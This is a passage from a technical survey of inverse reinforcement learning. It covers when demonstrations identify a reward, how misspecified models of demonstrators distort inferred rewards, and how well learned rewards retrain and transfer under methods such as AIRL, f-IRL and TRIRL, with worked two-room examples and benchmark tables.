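With maximum-entropy demonstrators, two environments can be enough. In the two rooms, let p be the reward for pressing left and d the extra reward for a step in B. The log odds of pressing left are p + γd. The demonstrator with γ = 0.9 presses left 71% of the time, which gives

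p + 0.9d = 0.9

A second demonstrator with the same reward but γ = 0.5 presses left 62% of the time, so p + 0.5d = 0.5. Combined with the first demonstrator's equation, this gives d = 1 and p = 0, so the reward is for being in B. Swapping the exits also determines the reward. The first demonstrator would then press left 29% of the time, so p − 0.9d = −0.9, which gives the same answer when combined with that demonstrator's original equation.

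Cao and colleagues prove the general result. Two demonstrators who share a reward determine it up to a constant if their environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that

w(s) − γ₁ E₁[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ₂ E₂[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two sets of dynamics. In other words, no shaping that could hide in the first environment could also hide in the second, apart from an added constant.

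If the task has a deadline, a second environment may not be needed. At the last step the future no longer matters, so the demonstrator's choice reveals p directly. For this to work, Cao and colleagues require a reward that doesn't change over time, a known final reward, and actions that lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one that a computer can check. For |S| states, they stack the equations for all actions into a matrix with 2|S| columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. If only the discount factor differs, it is enough to subtract each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action, stack the results, and check that the stack has rank |S| − 1. On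 a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward up to a constant using two levels of randomness in the movements, and also using two discount factors.

The condition fails whenever part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent. If sunny days earn more than rainy ones whatever the agent does, the difference adds the same amount to every policy's return, so adding more demonstrators can't reveal it. In a model of a firm's investments, where the firm can't affect random shocks to productivity, the matrix had rank 552, but the condition required 799. Restricting the reward to a few known features can solve this. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward in this model was a weighted sum of three known features, they could identify it exactly.

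Cao and colleagues note that even if the equations pass the test, they may be nearly redundant, and then small errors in the estimated policies or dynamics can cause large errors in the reward. Collecting demonstrations also takes a lot of effort, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose environments that require as few demonstrations as possible. Environments can differ greatly in how much they reveal about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where a reward learned in the first also works in the second, but not the other way round.

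### Returning the whole set

Another response is to return every reward that fits, known as the feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this set for an optimal demonstrator and episodes of H steps. A reward belongs to it if, at every step,

r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − (penalty if the demonstrator never takes a in s)

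where V is any function of the state and step, the penalties are zero or more, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The first two terms are shaping without a discount. The free penalties reflect the fact that the data don't show how bad the rejected actions are.

To estimate the set, a program has to learn where the rejected actions lead, since an action that leads somewhere better would make the demonstrator's choice suboptimal. Metelli and colleagues allow it to try any action in any state. For S states, A actions, accuracy ε and a failure probability of δ, they prove that the number of trials needed in the worst case is of the order of

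(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

and that simply trying every action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. With 20 states, four actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1/32, their lower bound is about 360,000 trials, even if the demonstrator's policy is already known. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

Narrowing the set of possible rewards by assumption can make the estimate fragile. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrator picks an action that leads to state B rather than state A slightly more often than the alternative does. Then B must be worth at least as much as A. If a small error in the estimated dynamics reverses which action is more likely to lead to B, it also reverses the conclusion. Metelli and colleagues show that this can happen however small the error is, while the unrestricted set changes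 only gradually.

Recordings alone rarely show where rejected actions lead. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) therefore describes work that tries to find the largest set inside the feasible set and the smallest set containing it that such data allow.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Training a policy requires a single reward, and Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee for the set relates to guarantees for one member. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing approaches into three groups. Some use any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. Others choose the policy whose worst loss over all the fitting rewards is smallest, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The rest minimise the average loss.

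Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average reward, but averaging over all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies, because more rewards make those policies optimal. They therefore adjust the range so that, in the original environment, every policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. The average reward then has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, it is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other in the states visited. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, it is log π(a|s).

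In the two rooms, the first formula is the reward for pressing left. Lazzati and Metelli tested such rewards on a grid where the arrow actions were reversed in the new environment. The resulting policies largely replayed the demonstrator's actions, although those actions now moved the agent the opposite way. Replaying them is reasonable if the actions themselves matter, but it fails if the demonstrator wanted to reach a place. Giving every policy equal weight still involves an assumption about which of these is more likely.

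Other proposals make the assumption explicit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for a reward with a simple structure, such as one that rarely changes over time. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a single least-squares reward as the target, so that it can measure the error of an estimate. Kim and colleagues, whose feasible sets allow for imperfect demonstrators, also propose ways to handle the ambiguity that remains in the set.

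### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to match the demonstrator in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues find that unlimited data of most kinds are enough to compute an optimal policy there, with noiseless comparisons as the main exception. Ho and Ermon's method doesn't need a meaningful reward once the behaviour matches. But a training algorithm may not find the optimal policy, and the result then depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies, which an optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine.

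The ambiguity is the central problem for anyone who wants to learn the reward itself. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a change in regulation, because the change alters how people behave. Predicting those effects requires knowing the reward people actually pursue. Amin and Singh accept imitation as a reasonable goal, but they aim to identify the reward.

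The two groups accept the theorems but disagree about whether the reward has to work in other environments. Rolland and colleagues show that even working in a new environment may not require the exact reward. If observing a third demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow the set of rewards that fit the first two demonstrators, every reward in that set gives an optimal policy there. Otherwise, at least one of those rewards does not.

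They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The wind changes independently of the agent, so the reward is never fully identifiable. After four demonstrators, each facing a different wind pattern, further demonstrators added no information about the reward. A policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced. These results were calculated from exact policies and dynamics, so they don't show how well a reward learned from a few recordings will transfer.

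## When the assumptions about the demonstrator or the environment fail

The theorems on identifiability cover demonstrators who behave exactly as the method assumes, in an environment that the method knows. Real demonstrators forget, misjudge and act out of habit, and a learner may have a different body or different sensors. The main families of methods rely on these assumptions:

| Method | The demonstrator | Dynamics | The recordings must include |
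|---|---|---|---|
| IRL with an optimal demonstrator | Always takes a best action | Same for demonstrator and learner | Everything that influenced the choices |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Favours high returns, with random mistakes of one particular form | Same | Everything that influenced the choices |
| Adversarial imitation | Is good enough to be worth matching | Same | Everything the reward depends on |
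| Behavioural cloning | Takes actions worth copying | Same | Everything that influenced both the choices and the outcome |
| Ranked trajectories | Can be bad, if the ranking is mostly right | The reward must still apply where the policy trains | Everything the reward depends on |
| Ranking by injected noise | Is better than random, and gets worse with noise | Same, since the clone has to work | Actions, and everything the reward depends on |
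| Bounds on each demonstrator's shortfall | Falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount | Same | Everything the reward depends on |
| Training on examples with known rewards | Behaves like the demonstrators in the examples | Same as in the examples | Enough to indicate the task |

### Separating goals from errors

An observer who doesn't know how good a demonstrator is has to infer both the reward and the process that turns it into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward.

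The robot in the two rooms always presses the left button, which leads to room B. It may want to be in B and choose well, want to be in A and always choose the worst action, or want nothing and press left regardless. Watching it in more environments doesn't distinguish the first two explanations. If someone swaps the exits and the robot switches to the right button, it could still be a good planner that wants B or a perfectly bad one that wants A.

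Because of this ambiguity, a learner can fall far short of the best return. If a reward and its negative are both possible, a policy's shortfalls under the two rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst returns. In the two rooms that gap is 9 points, so every policy falls at least 4.5 points short under one of the two rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

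The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to that minimum, because a few lines of code can build them from the policy:

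- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
- the same pair with both parts reversed, so that the planner picks the lowest reward and the person's actions earn −1

Reversing both parts of the correct pair also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

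The correct planner-reward pair is probably more complex than the useless ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of participants' social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as a mistake, so the correct pair contains judgements that the policy doesn't. The argument also depends on the choice of programming language, since a contrived language could give the correct pair a one-symbol name.

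People nevertheless infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for a program. In the two-room example, two assumptions are enough. If we assume that the robot does better than random, its reward can't favour A or be the same for every outcome, although it may be for pressing left. If we also assume that the reward depends only on the room, it must favour B. Behaviour can't confirm either assumption, so we need to know how much damage a wrong one would do.

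### How wrong the model can be

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly when a wrong model of the demonstrator still leads to nearly the right reward. Their measure of the distance between two rewards ignores potential shaping, scale and other changes that don't affect the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. For the maximum-entropy model, the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one if and only if the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one.

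Suppose the robot's reward depends only on the room. If it gets one point for each step in B and γ = 0.9, the model predicts that it presses left 71% of the time. If it actually presses left 65% of the time, the inferred reward for B is 0.69, which is harmless because only the scale has changed. If it presses left 45% of the time, the inferred reward is −0.22, and a learner would avoid B.

The less the demonstrator cares about an outcome, the smaller the mistake needed to infer the wrong reward. With a reward of 0.001 for B, the robot presses left 50.02% of the time, and with −0.001 it does so 49.98% of the time. The policies are almost identical, but the rewards are opposite. Skalse and Abate use this to prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the maximum-entropy model, can guarantee a small error in the reward, however small the error in the observed policy. The proof allows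 for demonstrators who are almost indifferent, so it is less worrying for those with strong preferences.

A wrong discount factor can do just as much damage. As in the earlier calculation with two demonstrators, the log odds of pressing left are p + γd, where p is the reward for pressing left and d the reward for a step in B. The true values, p = 0 and d = 1, give 0.9. A learner that wrongly assumes γ = 0.91 will accept any reward with

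p + 0.91d = 0.9

One such reward is d = 100 and p = −90.1. With the true discount factor, γ = 0.9, the log odds are −90.1 + 0.9 × 100 = −0.1, so the best policy is never to press left. A robot trained on this reward with the true discount factor stays in A and gets a true return of 0 instead of 9.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make a difference, any error in the discount factor γ, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. The same is true of an error in the assumed dynamics. Some error in γ is hard to avoid, because estimates of how people discount the future vary a lot. A wrong assumption about how randomly the demonstrator acts does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the reward.

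Restricting the candidate rewards can limit the damage, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. In the example, the smaller the error in γ, the larger d has to be before the best policy changes. If both p and d had to lie between −1 and 1, an error of 0.01 in γ would shift the log odds by at most 0.01. If the reward could depend only on the room, the learner would infer d = 0.99. The wrong γ also does no harm if the learner uses it for training too, because pressing left is then still the best policy. The theorems matter most when the goal is to learn the demonstrator's preferences, which is the use Skalse and Abate have in mind.

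The requirement is looser when only the optimal policy has to be right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studied the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with the value of taking it and then acting optimally. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions more often than any others. A demonstrator who makes varied mistakes can meet this condition, but one who consistently makes the same mistake doesn't.

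More realistic models of people may also help. Some researchers have modeled demonstrators as risk-averse or as using hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better than a constant γ. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them. The theorems describe the worst case, so better models could still bring steady improvement in practice.

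### Bounding each demonstrator's shortfall

Kim and colleagues do without a model of mistakes. They assume only that demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return by at most ε_k, and they keep every reward for which this is true. With occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1, the condition is

r·(ρ_π − ρ_k) ≤ ε_k for every policy π

where ρ_π and ρ_k are the occupancy measures of the policy and the demonstrator. Each condition is linear in the reward r. There are far too many policies to list, so Kim and colleagues introduce a value function v and write an equivalent set of constraints:

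v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state and action

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·ρ_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator

A standard linear-programming solver can handle these constraints. Each new demonstrator adds another, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues choose the reward in this set that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy known to be poor.

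Other estimators add up evidence from all the demonstrators, so many bad ones can outweigh a good one. Suppose there are two actions and only action 1 has any value. One demonstrator takes action 1 90% of the time, and nine others always take action 2. A maximum-entropy method that treats all ten as equally random assigns all the reward to action 2. Kim and colleagues prove that treating the bad demonstrators as more random only changes how many of them are needed to outweigh the good one. With a bound of 0.1 for the good demonstrator, their method rules out any reward that favours action 2 by more than 0.11, and adding bad demonstrators cannot loosen that constraint.

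Their counterexample for ranking methods has three actions, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. An expert always takes action 1. Two middling demonstrators take action 1 on, say, 5% of occasions and action 2 on the rest, and a bad one always takes action 3. The data contain three comparisons, all correct: the expert and both middling demonstrators each rank above the bad one. Under the T-REX formula, the wrong reward explains these comparisons better than the true one:

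| Rewards for actions 1, 2, 3 | Probability that a middling demonstrator ranks above the bad one | Probability that the expert ranks above the bad one | Probability of all three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

If the rewards must be nonnegative and add up to 1, the second row fits best, and a learner trained on it never takes action 1. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this error because the expert's bound of zero means action 1 must be optimal. The comparisons leave out this information because none of them ranks the expert above the middling demonstrators. With those two comparisons added, the ranking method would also make action 1 the best choice. The example shows only that correct but incomplete rankings can mislead.

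Bounds are most useful when demonstrators are good at different things and no one can say who is better overall. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how far the true optimal policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy method. In a similar test with a small language model, where each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool, the learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

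Someone has to supply the bounds, however. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose has no effect. In the two-action example, the bad demonstrators fall short by 1, so a bound of 0.5 would rule out the true reward. The units are also awkward. The rewards of all state-action pairs add up to 1, so on the grid, with 400 squares and five actions, the average reward is 0.0005. Suppose earlier demonstrators have visited 100 state-action pairs and a new one spends 30% of the time in others. Kim and colleagues guarantee that the new demonstrator narrows the set if the bound is below 0.3/100, or 0.003, although a looser bound may also work. Few people could judge a demonstrator that precisely, though many could say which of two attempts was better.

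When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. But measuring validation performance requires some independent evidence about the task, and the lack of such evidence may have been the original problem.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Another way to deal with mistakes is to collect examples of them. Supervised reward inference (SRI), a method by Schwarzer and colleagues, trains on tasks with known rewards and recordings of how people or robots behave in each. One network condenses a task's recordings into a list of numbers, and a second uses those numbers to predict the reward in a given state. The two networks are trained together to minimise squared error. SRI can then infer the reward for a new task from recordings alone.

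This answers Armstrong and Mindermann's objection by supplying the missing information from an outside source. If the demonstrators in the training tasks consistently go to the wrong room, the networks learn to account for that error when interpreting their behaviour, without a theory of what causes it.

When the behaviour is ambiguous, training with squared error makes the networks predict the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, the best policy for this average also has the highest expected return given the observed behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI approaches this optimum as the training set grows, provided the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best fit. But if a reward and its negative are equally likely, their average is zero, and the optimal policy is no better than a guess.

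The experiments used a simulated robot arm on two kinds of task, reaching for a point and picking up and placing an object. The score is 1 minus the final distance to the goal, measured as a share of the starting distance. In one test on the second task, the demonstrations showed the arm reaching towards the goal without touching the object. A policy trained on SRI's reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL all scored zero or less, which is unsurprising because they had no examples with known rewards and were designed to imitate the demonstrations.

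In another test, the recorded arm circled around the wrong position. The results depended on how much training data SRI had:

| Training tasks | States with known rewards per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The largest training set contained 12.8 million rewards, too many for a person to supply without a simulator. Schwarzer and colleagues think simpler tasks may need few enough rewards to collect by hand. When the labelled states didn't include every state a policy might reach, SRI sometimes learned a reward that the policy could exploit.

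SRI also assumes that behaviour in the new task comes from the same distribution as behaviour in the training tasks. A network trained on one group of people may infer the wrong rewards for another group with different habits, and recordings from the new task won't reveal the error, because their true rewards are unknown.

### When the dynamics differ

Even a perfect demonstrator can mislead a learner whose actions have different effects. For example, a car that learns from recordings of a heavier car will brake differently from it. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a maximum-entropy learner that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state. Their learner ignores the demonstrator's actions because the right action for a given goal depends on the dynamics.

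They compared this learner with one whose demonstrator had used the learner's own environment. The two learners' true returns differ by at most

γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

where R_max is the largest absolute reward in any state. To find D, take each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities in the two environments, and use the largest total. Suppose the learner's moves fail 1% more often than the demonstrator's, so that D is 0.02. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 points out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 198 points out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, meaning that some environments reach it, but many do much better. Swapping the exits in the two rooms makes D as large as it can be, yet a learner that matches states loses nothing, because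 it can press the other button.

A loss that shrinks with D is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that the smallest error in the dynamics can ruin the reward. Viano and colleagues bound the return of a policy in the learner's own environment, with a reward that depends only on the state, while Skalse and Abate compare the rewards themselves and let them depend on actions and next states. A small mismatch may therefore be acceptable for imitation even when it makes the inferred reward unreliable as an account of what the demonstrator wants.

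Sometimes the learner can't match the demonstrator. A demonstrator who crosses to B and stays spends 9 of 10 discounted steps there. If the learner's attempts to cross fail half the time, it can spend at most 8.2 there on average. Viano and colleagues test whether matching is possible by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution, but their test doesn't check that the solution consists of valid probabilities. In this example, the equations have a solution in which the learner crosses from A with probability 2.

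Viano and colleagues' robust method trains the learner to match the demonstrator under the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own. It does this by adding an opponent that interferes with the learner during training. They report that the method performed more stably than standard maximum-entropy IRL when the demonstrator's and learner's dynamics differed, in both small and continuous environments. The user still has to choose the distance by guessing how different the demonstrator's environment was.

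### When the demonstrator saw more than the learner

Recordings may also leave out something the demonstrator could see. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a lamp shows which one. The demonstrator sees the lamp and wins every time. If the recordings omit the lamp, the demonstrator seems to choose at random. A clone that reproduces this behaviour perfectly wins half the time, and more recordings don't help. Maximum-entropy IRL does no better, because it infers that the demonstrator has no preference between the rooms.

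The lamp causes trouble because it is linked to both the demonstrator's choice and the result of that choice. If the lamp affected only the choice, for instance because both rooms always contained a prize, the clone would do as well as the demonstrator. The learner also wouldn't need to see the lamp if it saw something else that carried the same information, such as a reflection, and the recordings included it.

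*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a formal test. The user draws a causal diagram, with arrows showing which variables affect which others, including variables that nobody recorded. A condition on the diagram then determines whether behavioural cloning can match the demonstrator's performance. If the user also knows something about the form of the reward, an extension based on IRL can produce a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator and sometimes better. Both results depend on the diagram being right, and drawing it takes knowledge of the environment that the recordings may not supply.

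## Whether a learned reward can train a new policy

Most scores for maximum-entropy and adversarial methods come from policies trained alongside the reward. These policies also learned from every earlier version of the reward, so their scores don't show whether the final version can train a policy by itself. To test this, an experimenter freezes the final reward and trains a new policy on it, either in the same environment (retraining) or in one with changed dynamics (transfer). If new policies succeed, the reward describes the task well enough to reuse; if none can learn from it, it was only useful for training the original policy in that run.

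Ranking methods face this test automatically. T-REX and D-REX freeze the reward before training the final policy, so their scores are already retraining scores.

### Local and global rewards

*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between local and global rewards. A local reward guides the current policy toward the demonstrator's behavior. A global reward can train a policy from scratch, because the best policy under it behaves like the demonstrator.

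The adversarial reward ln D − ln(1 − D) depends on how the current learner behaves. In the two-room example, a learner that crossed from A too often got −1.66 for crossing. A learner that crosses from A only 10% of the time and then stays in B gets +0.64 for the same action, so neither number measures how good crossing is.

A global reward may still fail to transfer. For example, a reward for pressing the left button trains a perfect policy in the original rooms but the worst possible policy after someone swaps the exits.

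### When a reward on states transfers

Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL's reward can transfer if it depends only on the state. They assume that the true reward also depends only on the state and that both rewards lead to the same maximum-entropy policy. The two rewards can then differ only by shaping with some potential f:

learned r(s) − true r(s) = γ E[f(s′)] − f(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, all the states that the agent can reach in one step from s must have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Their decomposability condition requires all states to be linked, which makes f constant. The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant and leads to the right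 policy under any dynamics. They also proved a converse, that only a reward that depends on the state alone can work under all dynamics.

A robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step violates the condition, because each move changes the colour of its square. With γ = 0.9, adding −1 to the reward of every black square and +0.9 to that of every white square does not change the robot's policy. If a new environment lets the robot stand still, this hidden term rewards waiting on a white square. Letting the robot stand still during the demonstrations would have linked all the squares.

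Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for random outcomes, but the proof has a gap in that case, because only the average potential has to be the same for every action. If the agent can't affect the weather, for example, a bonus for sunny days can stay hidden even if all states are linked. The bonus would matter in a new environment where the agent could travel towards the sun.

A reward that depends only on the state also cannot include some ordinary terms, such as the penalty for large torques in the standard Ant task. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the condition on the dynamics and studies how transferable rewards work with different policy-learning algorithms.

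### The maze and the disabled Ant

Fu and colleagues first tested the theorem on random environments with 16 states and four actions. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics was optimal. With a reward that could also depend on the action, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The opening past the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced policies that reached the goal. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.

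In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of the Ant's legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward turned the body to face forward and crawled on the other two legs, a gait that appeared in no demonstration. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. GAIL's policy scored −59, but they ran it unchanged, whereas AIRL's policy was trained on the disabled body. The comparison therefore shows that the old gait no longer worked, but it doesn't show that GAIL would have failed with the same training.

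The state-only reward also made imitation worse. On the ordinary HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 892 with it and 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) repeated the transfer tests with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience. The reward worked in the maze, with results that varied a lot between runs, but failed on the disabled Ant. Arnob suggests that Fu and colleagues' choice of leg lengths may have made their task easier. Arnob also continued training the old policy instead of starting afresh, and notes that such a policy explores little.

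Arnob's SAC agent scored 1,089 on the disabled Ant when trained with the true reward. If Arnob and Fu and colleagues used the same version of the task, the score of 316 that Fu and colleagues got with the true reward reflects the limits of their training algorithm, and AIRL's score of 130 is only about an eighth of what an agent can achieve.

### f-IRL on the same Ant

f-IRL, the method of Ni and colleagues, learns a reward for states without using a discriminator's output as the reward. It trains the policy on the current reward, then adjusts the reward's parameters to bring the learner's state visits closer to the demonstrator's. The gradient it descends is

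(1/αT) × Cov( Σ h(ρ_demo(s)/ρ_π(s)), Σ ∇r(s) )

where T is the episode length, α is the weight on entropy, h is a decreasing function set by the choice of divergence, and both sums run over the states of a trajectory. The covariance is taken across the learner's trajectories. Each update raises the reward of trajectories through states that the demonstrator visits more often than the learner does.

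Ni and colleagues froze the rewards learned from one demonstration and used them to train new policies in the same environments. With f-IRL's rewards, these policies reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on HalfCheetah and 82% on Ant. Rewards from their version of maximum-entropy IRL did about as well, with 93%, 92%, 96% and 79%. The new policy trained with AIRL's reward for HalfCheetah reached −3%, but AIRL's original policy had reached only 19%.

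They then used the disabled Ant for a transfer test:

| What controlled the disabled Ant | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's old policy | −59 |
| New policy on AIRL's reward | 130 |
| New policy on f-IRL's reward | 141 |
| New policy on the maximum-entropy reward | 146 |
| New policy on f-IRL's reward, best run with up to 50 demonstrations | 233 |
| New policy on the true reward | 316 |

The scores for GAIL, AIRL and the true reward come from Fu and colleagues. Ni and colleagues list GAIL's score as −30, but that is its score in the maze. Their score of 233 for f-IRL is also not comparable with the others, because they picked the best run only for that method. In the main comparison, f-IRL did no better than maximum-entropy IRL. Both methods learned to move the damaged body forward but scored well below a policy trained on the true reward.

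### TRIRL: correcting the reward to fit the policy

Classical maximum-entropy IRL produces a global reward because it finds the best policy for each version of the reward before changing it. Diwan and colleagues' method, TRIRL, takes only small policy steps, as adversarial methods do, but then adjusts the reward so that the new policy is the best one for it. Each round has five steps:

1. Start with a reward r and the policy π that is best for it under the maximum-entropy model.
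2. Train a classifier to estimate ln(ρ_demo/ρ_π), the log ratio of the demonstrator's state-action counts to the learner's.
3. Propose the reward r̃ = (1 − ε) r + ε β ln(ρ_demo/ρ_π), where ε is the step size and β sets how much matching the demonstrator matters relative to entropy.
4. Find the best policy for r̃ within a trust region, meaning among policies whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from π is below a limit.
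5. Replace r̃ with the reward given by the same formula with a smaller step, ε/(1 + η).

The number η is the Lagrange multiplier for the trust-region constraint. It is zero if the constraint has no effect and grows as the constraint restricts the policy more strongly.

The correction works because a policy that maximises reward and entropy while paying a price η for moving away from π is also the unrestricted best policy for a different reward:

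r̃/(1 + η) + η/(1 + η) × ln π(a|s)

Since π was the best policy for r, ln π equals r plus potential shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy. The expression therefore has the same best policy as a weighted average of r̃ and r. For example, if an action's current reward is 2, the target β ln(ρ_demo/ρ_π) is 4, and ε is 0.5, then r̃ is 3. If η is 4, the new policy is the best one for a reward of 3/5 + 4/5 × 2 = 2.2. Moving 0.5/(1 + 4) = 0.1 of the way from 2 to 4 also gives 2.2.

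TRIRL adds each log ratio, a local correction, to the reward built up in earlier rounds, whereas an adversarial method uses that correction as its whole reward. TRIRL starts with a reward of zero and a uniformly random policy, which is the best policy for that reward. In theory, the policy in each later round is therefore also the best one for that round's reward.

Diwan and colleagues also prove that each update moves the reward in a direction that improves the maximum-entropy objective, but this guarantees improvement only if the step is small enough. TRRO, the method of Chen and colleagues, guarantees improvement for the full step, but its penalty is so large that the reward never changes.

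With neural networks, neither the policy nor the classifier is exact. TRIRL also keeps a store of recent classifiers, compresses older corrections into one network, and limits the policy change in every state instead of on average. Ablations suggest that the correction itself matters, since GAIL with the same trust-region updates and TRIRL without the corrected reward both did poorly. On a scale where 1 is the expert's level, TRIRL's aggregate imitation score across eight locomotion tasks was 0.79, compared with 0.33 for GAIL.

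### Training, retraining and transfer

To test the reward itself, Diwan and colleagues froze it and trained new policies with PPO from new random starting points. They reused the changed maze and the disabled Ant, and added two HalfCheetah tasks, one with a headwind of 5 metres per second and one in Martian gravity. NEAR fixes its reward before policy training, so its training and retraining scores are the same by design.

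| Task | Method | Training | Retraining | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| | NEAR | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| | NEAR | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| HalfCheetah | TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (wind), 0.30 (Mars) |
| | AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 (wind), −0.10 (Mars) |
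| | NEAR | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 (wind), −0.06 (Mars) |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| | AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | – |
| | NEAR | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |

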